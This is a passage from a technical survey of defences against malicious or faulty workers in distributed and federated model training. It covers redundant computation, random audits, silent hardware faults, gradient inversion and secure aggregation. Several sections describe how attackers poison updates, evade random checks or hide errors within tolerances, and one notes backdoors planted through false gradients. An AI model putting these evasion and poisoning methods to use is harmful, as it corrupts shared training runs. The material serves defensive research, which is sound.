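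Unrepresentative data did the most harm when the server used a plain angle filter, which rejects any update pointing away from the server's own direction. On a somewhat less uneven EMNIST split (α = 0.3), with the server's loss given full weight, accuracy fell to 61% without attackers and 36% with 30% malicious workers, compared with 85% and 83% without the filter. Mai and colleagues explain that once the model suited the server's images, the filter rejected the workers' updates and learning stopped. The score-based filter avoided this because it always kept half the updates.

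These results are for two simple attacks, and Mai and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. They didn't test attackers who know the reference data and design updates to score well on that data.

Instead of rejecting updates, a server can pull them towards its reference direction. In DRAG, a method for honest workers with different data, Xiao and colleagues replace an update g with

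(1 − λ)·g + λ·|g|·r/|r|

where r is the reference direction and λ = c·(1 − cos φ), with φ the angle between g and r. If c = 0.5, an update that already points along r doesn't change, one at right angles becomes an equal mix of itself and the reference direction, and one pointing the opposite way becomes a step of the same length along r. DRAG takes r from past updates, which attackers could corrupt. Its Byzantine-resistant version, BR-DRAG, computes r from a small vetted dataset at the server, and Xiao and colleagues prove convergence under a weaker assumption about the proportion of malicious workers than is usual. Honest workers with unusual data are still pulled towards the server's view of the problem, so the quality of the reference data matters here too.

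A federation may have trouble obtaining good reference data. As Chen and colleagues point out, samples that represent the workers' data well may resemble the private records that federated learning is supposed to protect. Synthetic images avoid this problem but are less likely to be representative. An operator who already holds the training data doesn't face this tradeoff, and can recompute updates as well as score them.

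## Repeating computations when the server holds the data

An operator that holds the training data can give the same examples to several workers and compare the gradients they return. Honest workers given the same parameters and examples should return the same gradient, so if two gradients differ, at least one is wrong, no matter how much the examples vary. A federated server can't make this comparison because it doesn't hold the training data.

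Giving several workers the same examples also prevents an attacker from passing off a false answer as random variation. In the ±1 example, the server couldn't reject a false −0.06 because an honest worker with other examples had sent the same value. But if three workers receive the same 100 numbers, and two return −0.20 while the third returns −0.06, the third answer is as clearly wrong as 1,000 would be.

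### Enough copies to recover the exact gradient

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the server needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient to tolerate f Byzantine workers. At least f + 1 of those copies are honest, so the correct gradient always wins a majority vote. With only 2f copies, half may be false. The paper also proves that no method of encoding the gradients can guarantee exact recovery with fewer than 2f + 1 copies.

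In the simplest version of DRACO, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, where f is the number of Byzantine workers, and gives each group a different part of the batch. It takes the majority answer in each group and sums these answers. If two of fifteen workers are Byzantine, there are three groups of five, and each worker computes five times as many gradients as it would if no work were repeated.

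In a second version, which doesn't need separate groups, the server arranges the parts of the batch in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive parts. Each worker sends a single weighted sum of its gradients. The weights let the server identify the false sums and recover the correct total from the rest.

Both versions produce the same model as a run without attackers, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies, with no extra assumptions about noise, convexity or the similarity of the workers' data. Repeating computations doesn't help against poisoned examples, though, because all the honest workers compute the same poisoned gradient.

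Chen and colleagues measured training time on 45 workers, five of them Byzantine. Tolerating five Byzantine workers requires 11 copies of each computation. The table gives the average seconds per training step for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, when the attackers sent constant values.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
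| DRACO with group votes | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO multiplied the computation by 13 but the total time by only 2.3, because the machines spent most of each step communicating. With faster links, the extra computation would take up a larger share of the total time. The geometric median's poor results also depend on its implementation. On a smaller classifier with attackers that reversed their gradients, DRACO reached 88% accuracy about four times as fast as the geometric median, which never reached 90%.

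### More copies only after a disagreement

Most of DRACO's repeated computations are unnecessary when nobody sends a false gradient. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) therefore separates detecting a false gradient from identifying its sender. The server first gives each example to f + 1 workers. At least one of them is honest, so if all the answers agree, they are correct. If they disagree, the server gives the example to f more workers, takes the majority of the 2f + 1 answers and excludes every worker that sent a different answer.

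The server removes at least one Byzantine worker after each disagreement, so disagreements can occur in at most f rounds. Over a long run, the average number of copies of each computation is therefore close to f + 1.

The server can save much more computation by checking only in randomly chosen rounds. In the other rounds, each example goes to one worker and the server uses the plain mean. The server waits until the gradients have arrived before deciding whether to check them, so a Byzantine worker can't time its false gradients to avoid checks. If the server checks with probability q and the worker sends a false gradient with probability p in each round, the worker goes undetected for t rounds with probability at most (1 − qp)^t. With checks in 1% of rounds, a worker that always sends false gradients has at most a 37% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds and a 0.7% chance for 500.

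The table compares the three schemes for five Byzantine workers.

| Scheme | Copies of each example | False gradients that enter the model |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 11 | None |
| Reactive copies | 6, rising to 11 in at most five rounds | None |
| Reactive copies in 1% of rounds | About 1.05 on average | Those sent before the server catches the culprits |

Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the share of computed gradients that the server uses, averaged over rounds. Their formula gives at least 99% for the last scheme. This average understates the extra computation, because it gives a rare round with many copies the same weight as a round with little computation. Across all rounds combined, the server uses about 95% of the computed gradients.

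Random checks also let some false gradients through. Gupta and Vaidya argue that these do no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point once the workers sending them are removed. This is convincing for a loss with one minimum, but a deep network's loss has many, so early false gradients may affect which one training reaches. A single enormous gradient can also ruin the parameters in one step. The operator could restore parameters saved before the attack, but would first have to find out when the attack began.

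### Three copies and a robust rule

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) gives up exact recovery so that it needs fewer copies of each computation. The server divides the workers at random into small groups, usually of three, and gives all members of a group the same examples. Each group's vote is its majority answer, or zero if there is no majority. The server then combines the votes with a robust rule. If that rule is the median, the server averages the votes in batches and takes the median of the averages.

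A false vote now requires at least two Byzantine workers in the same group of three. When the server divides 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, into 15 groups, the expected number of false votes is 0.43. The Byzantine share falls from 11% of workers to an average of 3% of votes. Larger groups reduce the number of false votes exponentially. Rajput and colleagues proved that if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of f, only a small constant number of false votes is likely to remain. Their proof requires that fewer than about one worker in 80 be Byzantine.

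They tested a much larger share of attackers, five of 45 workers, using an attack that stays within the honest workers' spread. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| MultiKrum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |

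Voting may explain only part of the improvement. With DETOX, each worker averaged over 96 examples instead of 32, so the honest gradients were also less noisy, which made malicious gradients harder to disguise. The workers did three times as much computation, but each round took as little as a third of the time because the server had fewer vectors to compare.

### Why the groups must be unpredictable

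Suppose 15 workers form five groups of three, and three workers are Byzantine. If the server draws the groups at random after the attacker has chosen which machines to corrupt, the first Byzantine worker can be in any group. Of the 14 remaining places, 12 are in other groups, so the second avoids the first with probability 12/14. The third then avoids both with probability 9/13. The chance that some group has a corrupt majority is therefore

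1 − (12/14) · (9/13) ≈ 0.41

At most one group can have a corrupt majority, because two such groups would require four Byzantine workers. On average, about 8% of the votes are false, compared with 20% of the gradients when no computation is repeated.

An attacker who sees the groups first can corrupt two members of the same group. One vote in five is then false in every round, even though the server has tripled the workers' computation. With six Byzantine workers, the attacker can control three of the five groups and therefore the median. Without copies, those six would be 40% of the workers, too few to control the median.

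DETOX draws its groups once and keeps them throughout training. The 41% is therefore the chance that one group is corrupt for the whole run, unless the attacker can learn the groups and take over another machine during training. If the server redraws the groups every round, about 41% of rounds contain a false vote, and knowing an old grouping doesn't help the attacker.

Even if the server keeps group assignments secret, Byzantine workers that communicate can compare their examples and discover that they are in the same group. They can then send false gradients only when they have a majority in the group, and compute honestly otherwise. If two workers in a group of three do this, a server that blames the minority would exclude the honest worker.

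### Assignments that limit an informed attacker

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assigns data to workers in a way that limits the damage even if the attacker knows the assignment. With 15 workers, the server divides the batch into 25 pieces and gives each piece to three workers, so each worker handles five. No two workers share more than one piece, so two Byzantine workers can outvote the honest worker on at most one of the 25 pieces, and three can do so on at most three.

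The server assigns pieces to workers using Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. It arranges the 25 pieces in a five-by-five grid and lays three Latin squares over it, each with five symbols. Each worker receives the five pieces under one symbol of one square. The server chooses the squares so that any two workers from different squares share exactly one piece, while workers from the same square share none.

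Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's *Aspis* (2021) goes further by creating a separate piece for every possible set of three workers. Fifteen workers need 455 pieces, and every pair of workers shares 13 of them. The server links two workers if they return the same results for all their shared pieces, so all the honest workers are linked to one another. If there is only one largest fully linked set, the server treats its members as honest and ignores the other workers.

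This exposes Byzantine workers that send false gradients for every piece. A careful attacker can instead make two sets of workers look equally plausible to the server. Among seven workers, for example, Byzantine workers 1, 2 and 3 might disagree with workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with worker 7, so the server can't tell whether {1, 2, 3, 7} or {4, 5, 6, 7} is the honest set. It then takes a majority vote on each piece, followed by the coordinate-wise median of the results. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy proved that this attack is the strongest possible against Aspis, and that with three copies of each piece it corrupts C(2f, 3)/2 pieces.

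The next table uses that formula and their results for the other schemes to show the largest share of gradients that an attacker who knows the assignment can falsify. There are 15 workers, and each scheme that uses copies uses three.

| Byzantine workers | No copies | DETOX groups | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
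| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

Against an informed attacker, DETOX's groups never do better than single copies, and ByzShield stops helping at six Byzantine workers. Aspis does best in every row.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also report better accuracy. Against attacks that stay within the spread of honest gradients, ByzShield had an average advantage of at least 20% over the median alone and DETOX, with 25 workers, three or five of them Byzantine. For Aspis, they report an advantage of at least 35% over the same two methods, with 15 workers, two or four of them Byzantine. They chose which workers were Byzantine to do the most damage to each scheme, which is a harder test for DETOX than the random corruption it was designed for.

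Both schemes require much more communication, because each worker sends a separate gradient for each of its pieces. In one experiment with 25 workers, training took 3.1 hours with the median alone, 4.0 with DETOX and 10.8 with ByzShield. In Aspis, each of 15 workers handles 91 pieces, so for a model with a billion four-byte parameters, every worker would have to send 364 gigabytes per round. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy therefore recommend Aspis for fairly compact models. Finding the largest linked set took at most 15 milliseconds for 100 workers, although it can be very slow in general.

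Aspis also needs large batches, since each of the 455 pieces must contain at least one example. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) reduces the number of pieces in a version called Aspis+, which relies on reshuffling. Suppose seven workers form seven overlapping groups of three, so that each pair meets in exactly one group. Two Byzantine workers can outvote the honest third member of the group they share. If the server reshuffles the workers every round, the pair soon meets other honest workers and disagrees with them too. An honest worker can disagree with at most two others, because only two are Byzantine, so the server can identify both Byzantine workers once each has disagreed with three others. In the experiments, Aspis+ found all the Byzantine workers within about five rounds. It is meant for weaker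 attacks, in which the Byzantine workers are chosen at random and stay the same for several rounds.

All these votes are simplest when honest machines return exactly the same numbers. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure their honest workers returned identical gradients, and suggest grouping nearly equal answers where this isn't possible. An attacker can then hide an error within the allowed difference, but rounding errors are normally far smaller than the differences between gradients from different batches.

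### Machines that silently miscalculate

An operator that owns all its machines may still receive wrong gradients, even if no attacker controls any of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes hardware that returns wrong results without warning, usually because of a latent defect that appears only under certain conditions or after enough stress on the chip. Such faults can make a language model's parameters drift from their correct values while the pre-training loss stays similar, so an operator who watches only the loss may miss them.

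Other faults are easier to notice. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that faults can cause short spikes in the loss and in the length of the gradient, as well as invalid values that spread through later calculations. The paper's method uses these signs to detect potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest training step when it finds one. This effectively reduced the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The method resembles reactive redundancy, but the trigger is an unusual update rather than a disagreement between copies, so a fault that looks like ordinary noise would not cause a recomputation.

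Another option is to repeat only the most sensitive calculations. Language models use attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how strongly each part of a text should influence the others. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults in computing the queries and keys caused lasting deviations, while the location of a fault mattered much less during gradient computation. They therefore recompute the queries and keys, monitor a further signal for errors and rescale the gradients to make them less vulnerable. When they injected faults into two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, training stayed close to a fault-free run. The protection added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time, whereas repeating every calculation would double the work.

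Repeating every computation would be very expensive in a large run. For A.X K2, running everything twice and comparing the results would have taken 512 extra GPUs for about 70 days, and running it three times and taking a majority vote would have taken 1,024 extra. The machines would also have to compare their gradients before all-reduce adds them together, because the faulty machine can't be identified from the sum. It is unclear whether any operator repeats every computation when training a large language model, and the extra hardware makes it unlikely to be routine. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how often machines fail silently in production, which experiments with injected faults can't establish.

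Defective chips are in one way easier to handle than attackers, because they don't coordinate. Two of them are unlikely to return the same wrong gradient, so computing a gradient on two machines will usually reveal a fault, and a third machine will identify which one is defective. But intermittent faults are hard to catch with random checks. If a machine makes an error in one round out of 1,000 and the operator checks 1% of rounds, a check will coincide with an error once every 100,000 rounds on average. Repeating a suspicious step on the same machine may reproduce the error, but an operator that holds the data can send the step to a different machine.

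## Auditing untrusted workers on public and on private data

Gupta and Vaidya's random checks require a server that every worker trusts to assign examples and settle disputes. Volunteers who pool their computers may not have such a server, but they can audit one another if the training data are public.

### Checks without a trusted server

Gorbunov and colleagues built a protocol on this idea. Every worker signs its messages so that nobody can forge them, and one training step goes as follows:

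1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, and the worker computes its gradient on that batch.
2. The worker cuts the gradient into n parts and broadcasts a hash of each. A hash is a short code that changes if the data behind it change, so the worker can't substitute another gradient later.
3. Worker j collects part j from everyone, checks the parts against their hashes and combines them by centred clipping. It broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to all the others.
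4. The workers jointly draw a random number that no attacker can predict or influence. It sets the seeds for the next batches and picks a few workers as validators, each with one other worker to check.
5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own for the next step, and accuses the target if the two differ.
6. After an accusation, all the workers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the target if the accusation was right and the accuser if it was wrong.

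An attacker has to broadcast its hashes before the draw, so it can't save its false gradients for steps when nobody will check it.

Workers could also cheat in step 3, when they combine other workers' parts. Only worker j has all the copies of part j, so the others can't redo its sum. Instead, they use the fact that with centred clipping, the workers' clipped differences from a correct result add up to zero. The random number also fixes a random direction, and each worker broadcasts the dot product of that direction with its own clipped difference. These n numbers must add up to zero too. Worker j committed to its result before the direction was known, so it couldn't have chosen an error that this test would miss.

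Recomputation can't check a worker that refuses to send data, so the protocol lets any worker remove another, provided it leaves the run too. Attackers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If they hold 7 of 16 places and give up one to remove an honest worker, they are left with 6 of 14, a slightly smaller share.

One person could still join a training run under many names, which is known as a Sybil attack. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring newcomers to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their work counts, so that each false identity requires computing time. They describe this requirement as a heuristic.

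### Seven attackers among sixteen workers

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. The seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked on every step until the others banned them. Each step had one validator, and malicious validators never accused anyone.

The honest workers usually banned all seven dishonest workers within 150 steps. This is consistent with random selection, since catching all seven takes about 37 steps on average if the protocol draws validators and targets uniformly.

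With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except one that stayed within the honest workers' spread. Recovering from that attack required two validators, which used an eighth of the group's computing power. The two medians and ordinary centred clipping, which never exclude a worker, failed against most of the attacks. Without attackers, the protocol with strong clipping lowered final accuracy by only 0.6%.

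The group also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, with seven attackers among 16 machines and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model returned to its earlier loss much faster than training from scratch would have allowed. All these attacks aimed to disrupt training, so the experiments don't show whether a short burst of false gradients could leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses.

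### How much a cheat achieves before a check

A patient attacker would cheat on only some steps. If a worker cheats on 10% of its steps and the other workers audit a random 1% of all its steps, it goes undetected for t steps with probability (1 − 0.1 · 0.01)^t = 0.999^t, by the same formula as for Gupta and Vaidya's checks.

| Steps | Probability that an audit has caught the worker | False gradients sent by a worker still at large |
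|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | about 100 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | about 500 |

An audit is therefore almost certain to catch the worker in a long run, but this takes 1,000 steps on average, and by then the worker has sent an average of 100 false gradients. That average depends only on the audit rate, so an attacker who cheats less often avoids detection for longer but doesn't send more false gradients. A worker that cheats on every step sends an average of 100 in 100 steps, while one that cheats on 1% of its steps takes 10,000 steps to send as many.

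Random audits are weak against brief attacks. An attacker that needs only one false gradient escapes 99% of the time, and one that needs ten escapes about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

Audits limit the number of false gradients, but how much harm those gradients do also depends on the aggregation rule. A plain mean puts no limit on the harm. With centred clipping at length 1, ten workers and a learning rate of 0.01, each false gradient contributes at most 0.001 to the movement of the parameters, so 100 of them contribute at most 0.1.

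Gorbunov and colleagues prove that, because attackers can deviate only a finite number of times in expectation, and only by a limited amount each time, the number of steps needed to reach a high enough accuracy is of the same order as without attackers. Robust aggregation alone doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker who is never banned can keep deviating until training ends.

### When honest machines disagree

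Comparing hashes works only if the recomputed gradient matches the original in every digit. Because of rounding, two honest machines can get different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Different chips add up the terms of a gradient in different orders, and they may also combine operations or mix levels of precision differently. Even a slight difference between two gradients makes their hashes completely different. If the checker replays several steps in a row, the differences carry over into the parameters used for the next step, so the gap between the checker's results and the worker's can grow.

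One remedy is to force all machines to calculate in exactly the same way, which slows them down. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far honest machines disagree and accepts any difference within that range. In its setting, an owner pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. Before the work starts, someone runs the declared training on several kinds of chip and records the differences between the gradients. The permitted range covers a series of percentiles of these differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few parameters.

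The company saves its parameters at regular intervals and publishes commitments to them before a random draw selects which intervals a committee will replay. Saving every 2,000 steps took about a two-thousandth of the storage that saving at every step would require. The checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements.

In tests on language, vision and image-generation models, no attack passed the checks. The attacks included skipping data, reusing gradients, computing at lower precision and using knowledge of the permitted range. The method covers only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

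Checks that use tolerances can also reject honest workers. The highest false rejection rate was below 0.5% when the training settings matched those used in the initial measurements. If each of 100 independent checks had a false rejection rate of 0.5%, an honest worker would fail at least one 39% of the time.

Any tolerance also lets a dishonest machine hide small errors that add up over many steps, as Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. Their checker therefore also keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated on checked steps. With high probability, this limits the total hidden error over a whole run.

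Some trainers need to convince outsiders of facts about a training run long after it has finished, for instance that the model never saw the questions it was later tested on. For this purpose, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) produces a signed record of every update, containing hashes of the batch and the optimiser's state, and fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update. A random sample of updates is replayed in full.

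The fingerprint comes from multiplying the parameters by fixed random vectors. With two parameters and the vector (0.6, 0.8), adding 0.8 to the first parameter and subtracting 0.6 from the second leaves the fingerprint unchanged, but changing either one alone alters it. Liu and Sharma prove that in general a change that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter many parameters, so a replay can detect it more easily. For a model with two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour.

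### Workers that hold different layers

In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, every worker has the whole model. A single consumer graphics card can't hold a large language model, so some projects give each worker only a few layers. *Agora* (2026) describes an open run of this kind, in which 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 40 days. No participant ever had all the parameters, so none could have recomputed a full gradient alone.

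When each worker holds different layers of the model, it receives activations, the intermediate results of the earlier layers, and passes its own results to the next worker. Gradients pass back through the workers in reverse order. If one worker sends false activations, the honest workers after it compute correctly on bad inputs, so their results look wrong too.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SENTINEL* that random audits are too slow here because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Repeating every computation would catch these attacks but take half the machines. Their method places trusted checkers between the layers. Each checker keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and flags any worker whose values are unusually far from that average. It uses four measures of distance, including the share of values with the wrong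 sign, and adjusts its thresholds during training to keep false alarms rare.

When a checker flags a worker, it alerts the checkers further along so that they don't flag the honest workers there. A worker whose values exceed 100 times the threshold is banned immediately. Five smaller violations also lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

In tests with up to 176 workers and models of up to four billion parameters, the method's F1 score for identifying attackers, which penalises both missed attackers and false alarms, was usually above 90%. Weak attacks sometimes went undetected, but they had little effect on the loss.

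Despite its purpose, SENTINEL resembles robust aggregation more than an audit, because it compares workers with what is typical and never recomputes their work. It therefore depends on workers processing similar data. It also assumes that most workers at each stage are honest, that honest workers run the first and last layers, and that training starts with a period free of attackers.

### Scoring contributions in open runs

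Anyone can join a permissionless run without approval, so its organisers can expect some contributors to seek payment for little work. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe was the first such run to pre-train a language model, which had 1.2 billion parameters. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, assigns each participant different data in every round and pays through a blockchain.

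Gauntlet measures whether an update is useful instead of recomputing it. A validator scores each update by how much applying it lowers the loss on a small batch. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks a few participants in each round and keeps a long-term rating for each one, as in chess.

A participant could earn a good score by copying someone else's update, so the validator also compares the fall in the loss on the participant's assigned data with the fall on random data. With the ±1 numbers, suppose θ is 0.2 and a worker whose assigned batch averages 0.4 proposes raising θ by 0.02. That reduces the loss on its own batch by 0.0038 and increases the loss on a batch that averages 0.2 by 0.0002. If a second worker, whose assigned batch averages 0, copies the update, the loss on that worker's batch rises by 0.0042. A copier will sometimes pass by luck, so the validator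 averages the results over many rounds.

This test leaves participants more freedom than recomputation does. Lidin and colleagues want to let them process extra data or tune their settings, and early progress suggests that some did. But a participant could add poisoned examples to its assigned ones and still score well, as long as the ordinary loss fell. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that one bad update can enter the model before the participant's rating falls. They scale every update to the same length so that a huge one can't dominate.

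In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, it took 30 steps on its assigned data, then uploaded a compressed version of the total change to its model to cloud storage, where the others could download it. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them.

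The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6% to LLaMA's 84.3%. An open run can therefore produce a usable large model. But nobody knows how many participants were hostile, so the result is much weaker evidence about resistance to attack than Gorbunov and colleagues' controlled experiments.

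### Committing to private data

A federated server can't recompute a worker's gradient itself. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines jointly compute on data that none of them can read. Each machine receives only a share of the data, which looks random on its own.

Before training, every worker pays a deposit and publishes a single hash that commits it to its whole sequence of batches without revealing them. In each round, the worker computes a gradient on its own GPU, publishes the gradient's hash and splits the gradient into shares for a committee, which checks that the shares match the hash.

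A random draw then selects some workers for an audit. Each selected worker also splits its committed batch into shares, and the committee uses these to recompute the gradient. If the result differs too much from the gradient the worker submitted, the committee rejects the update and the worker loses its deposit. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, a validator finds a false gradient only after it has entered the model. Here the committee audits gradients before they enter the model, so a false one can enter only if the draw doesn't select the worker that submitted it.

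Exact agreement is again impossible, because secure computation represents numbers differently from a GPU. Su and colleagues set the tolerance from 100 honest training steps. If they had used only 20 steps, the committee would have rejected up to 32% of honest gradients in one test on longer texts. With 100, it rejected no honest gradients in their tests and accepted none of the false ones, which included reused, reversed and enlarged gradients. The committee audited every gradient in these tests, so the results show how accurate the audits were, but not how likely a gradient is to be audited.

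Auditing every step is expensive. The next table gives Su and colleagues' estimates for five workers training a tiny network of about 62,000 parameters for 1,000 rounds. The third column is the probability of catching a worker that skips the computation in 100 of those rounds. The deposit is the smallest that makes skipping unprofitable with a 10% margin, expressed as a multiple of the computing cost that skipping saves.

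| Share of gradients audited | Time for checking and aggregation | Chance of catching the worker | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 s | 63% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 96 s | 99.4% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 192 s | 99.997% | 1.11 |
| All | 1,920 s | 100% | none |

The times exclude communication, which can be a large part of the overhead of secure computation. The deposits deter only workers that want to save effort. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose a deposit, and Su and colleagues note that the benefit of such an attack to the attacker is hard to quantify.

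Another way to audit training on private data is to run the checker on the machine that holds the data. Ge and colleagues do this for a company that promises to train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one record. The company might leave out the noise because it makes the model less accurate. They run the checker in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose owner can't alter the program inside. The checker adds the noise, keeps the model and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the running time on most tasks, whereas training language models entirely inside the protected area took at least eight times as long. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a committee.

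### Correct computations on false data

If an OPFL audit succeeds, the worker's gradient matches the data it committed to, within the tolerance. The audit provides no evidence that those data are genuine. Su and colleagues say so, and leave poisoned data to other defences, such as robust aggregation.

In one of their tests, the attacker computed a gradient with false labels after committing to the true ones, so the committee's recomputation exposed the attack. If the attacker had changed the labels before committing, it would have passed every audit. In the ±1 example, a worker could likewise commit to a hundred made-up +1s. Its gradient of θ − 1 would be correct for those numbers, and six honest workers send the same gradient when the numbers are split by value.

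An attacker must commit to its invented examples before training starts, so it can't tailor them to the parameters it receives in each round. It also risks its deposit if it sends a gradient that its committed data wouldn't produce. On audited steps, a Byzantine worker can therefore do no more than a worker with a fixed poisoned dataset, apart from errors within the tolerance.

An auditor would need evidence from outside the training run, such as a hospital's original scans, to rule out invented data in a federation. Collecting that evidence could expose the records that federated learning is meant to keep private.

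## What a defence can see when updates must stay private

In federated learning the raw data stay with the workers, but the updates depend on those data and can reveal them. In the ±1 example, the gradient on a single number x is θ − x. The server has θ, so it can compute x. A gradient on a full share of 100 numbers reveals the share's mean, and therefore exactly how many +1s the worker holds.

A neural network's update has many more entries, which an attacker can sometimes use to separate the examples in a batch. In *No More Guessing* (2026), Diana, Xu and colleagues reconstructed all 2,048 of one worker's records, taken from an income dataset, within 11 rounds. With their method, the attacker also knows which reconstructions are correct. The conditions favoured the attack: the server sent parameters chosen to enable it, the worker used them without checking, the network's layers were fully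 connected, and each update was a single gradient step on the worker's whole dataset. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that workers can detect such tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients.

A server that doesn't tamper can still learn a lot. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report that an attacker who only observes an honestly trained network can recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. This result, too, is for single-step updates, not the many local steps of Federated Averaging.

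### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the workers' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of workers agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers hold the updates 12, 7 and 30. Workers 1 and 2 agree on 58, workers 1 and 3 on 91, and workers 2 and 3 on 25. Results wrap around at 100, so 161 becomes 61 and −26 becomes 74.

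| Worker | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +58 + 91 | 61 |
| 2 | 7 | −58 + 25 | 74 |
| 3 | 30 | −91 − 25 | 14 |
| Total | 49 | 0 | 149, which wraps to 49 |

On its own, each message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from it. Real updates are long lists of fractions, which the workers first convert to whole numbers. Each pair of workers then shares only a short seed, from which both generate the same long list of masks.

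If a worker drops out after agreeing on its masks, the masks no longer cancel. Without worker 1, for example, the other two messages add up to 88 instead of 37. In the protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), every worker gives the others shares of its secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining workers can together reconstruct the missing masks. If the missing message was only late, reconstructing its masks would expose the update inside it, so each worker also adds a private mask. The remaining workers help remove either a worker's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both.

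According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a practical version of secure aggregation called SecAgg less than doubles the communication and still works if a third of the devices drop out. It keeps the updates secret even from an attacker who controls a third of the devices and sees everything on the server. *LightSecAgg* (2021) points out that reconstructing the masks that hide the updates becomes a major bottleneck when there are many devices.

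SecAgg protects the workers' privacy but not the model. If worker 3 replaces its 30 with 80, it sends 64 instead of 14. Both look random, and the total rises to 99. The server can't compute the median from the total, because 49 could be the sum of 12, 7 and 30, whose median is 12, or of 1, 1 and 47, whose median is 1. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which the masks also hide. The server is left with the mean, which a single Byzantine worker can control.

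The sum of the updates may also reveal examples. For single-step updates, the average of several workers' gradients is the gradient on their pooled examples. Four workers with batches of 32 therefore give the server the same average as one worker with a batch of 128, a size within the range of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack. Secure aggregation then hides which worker held an example, but the server may still be able to recover the example.

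### Averages of small groups

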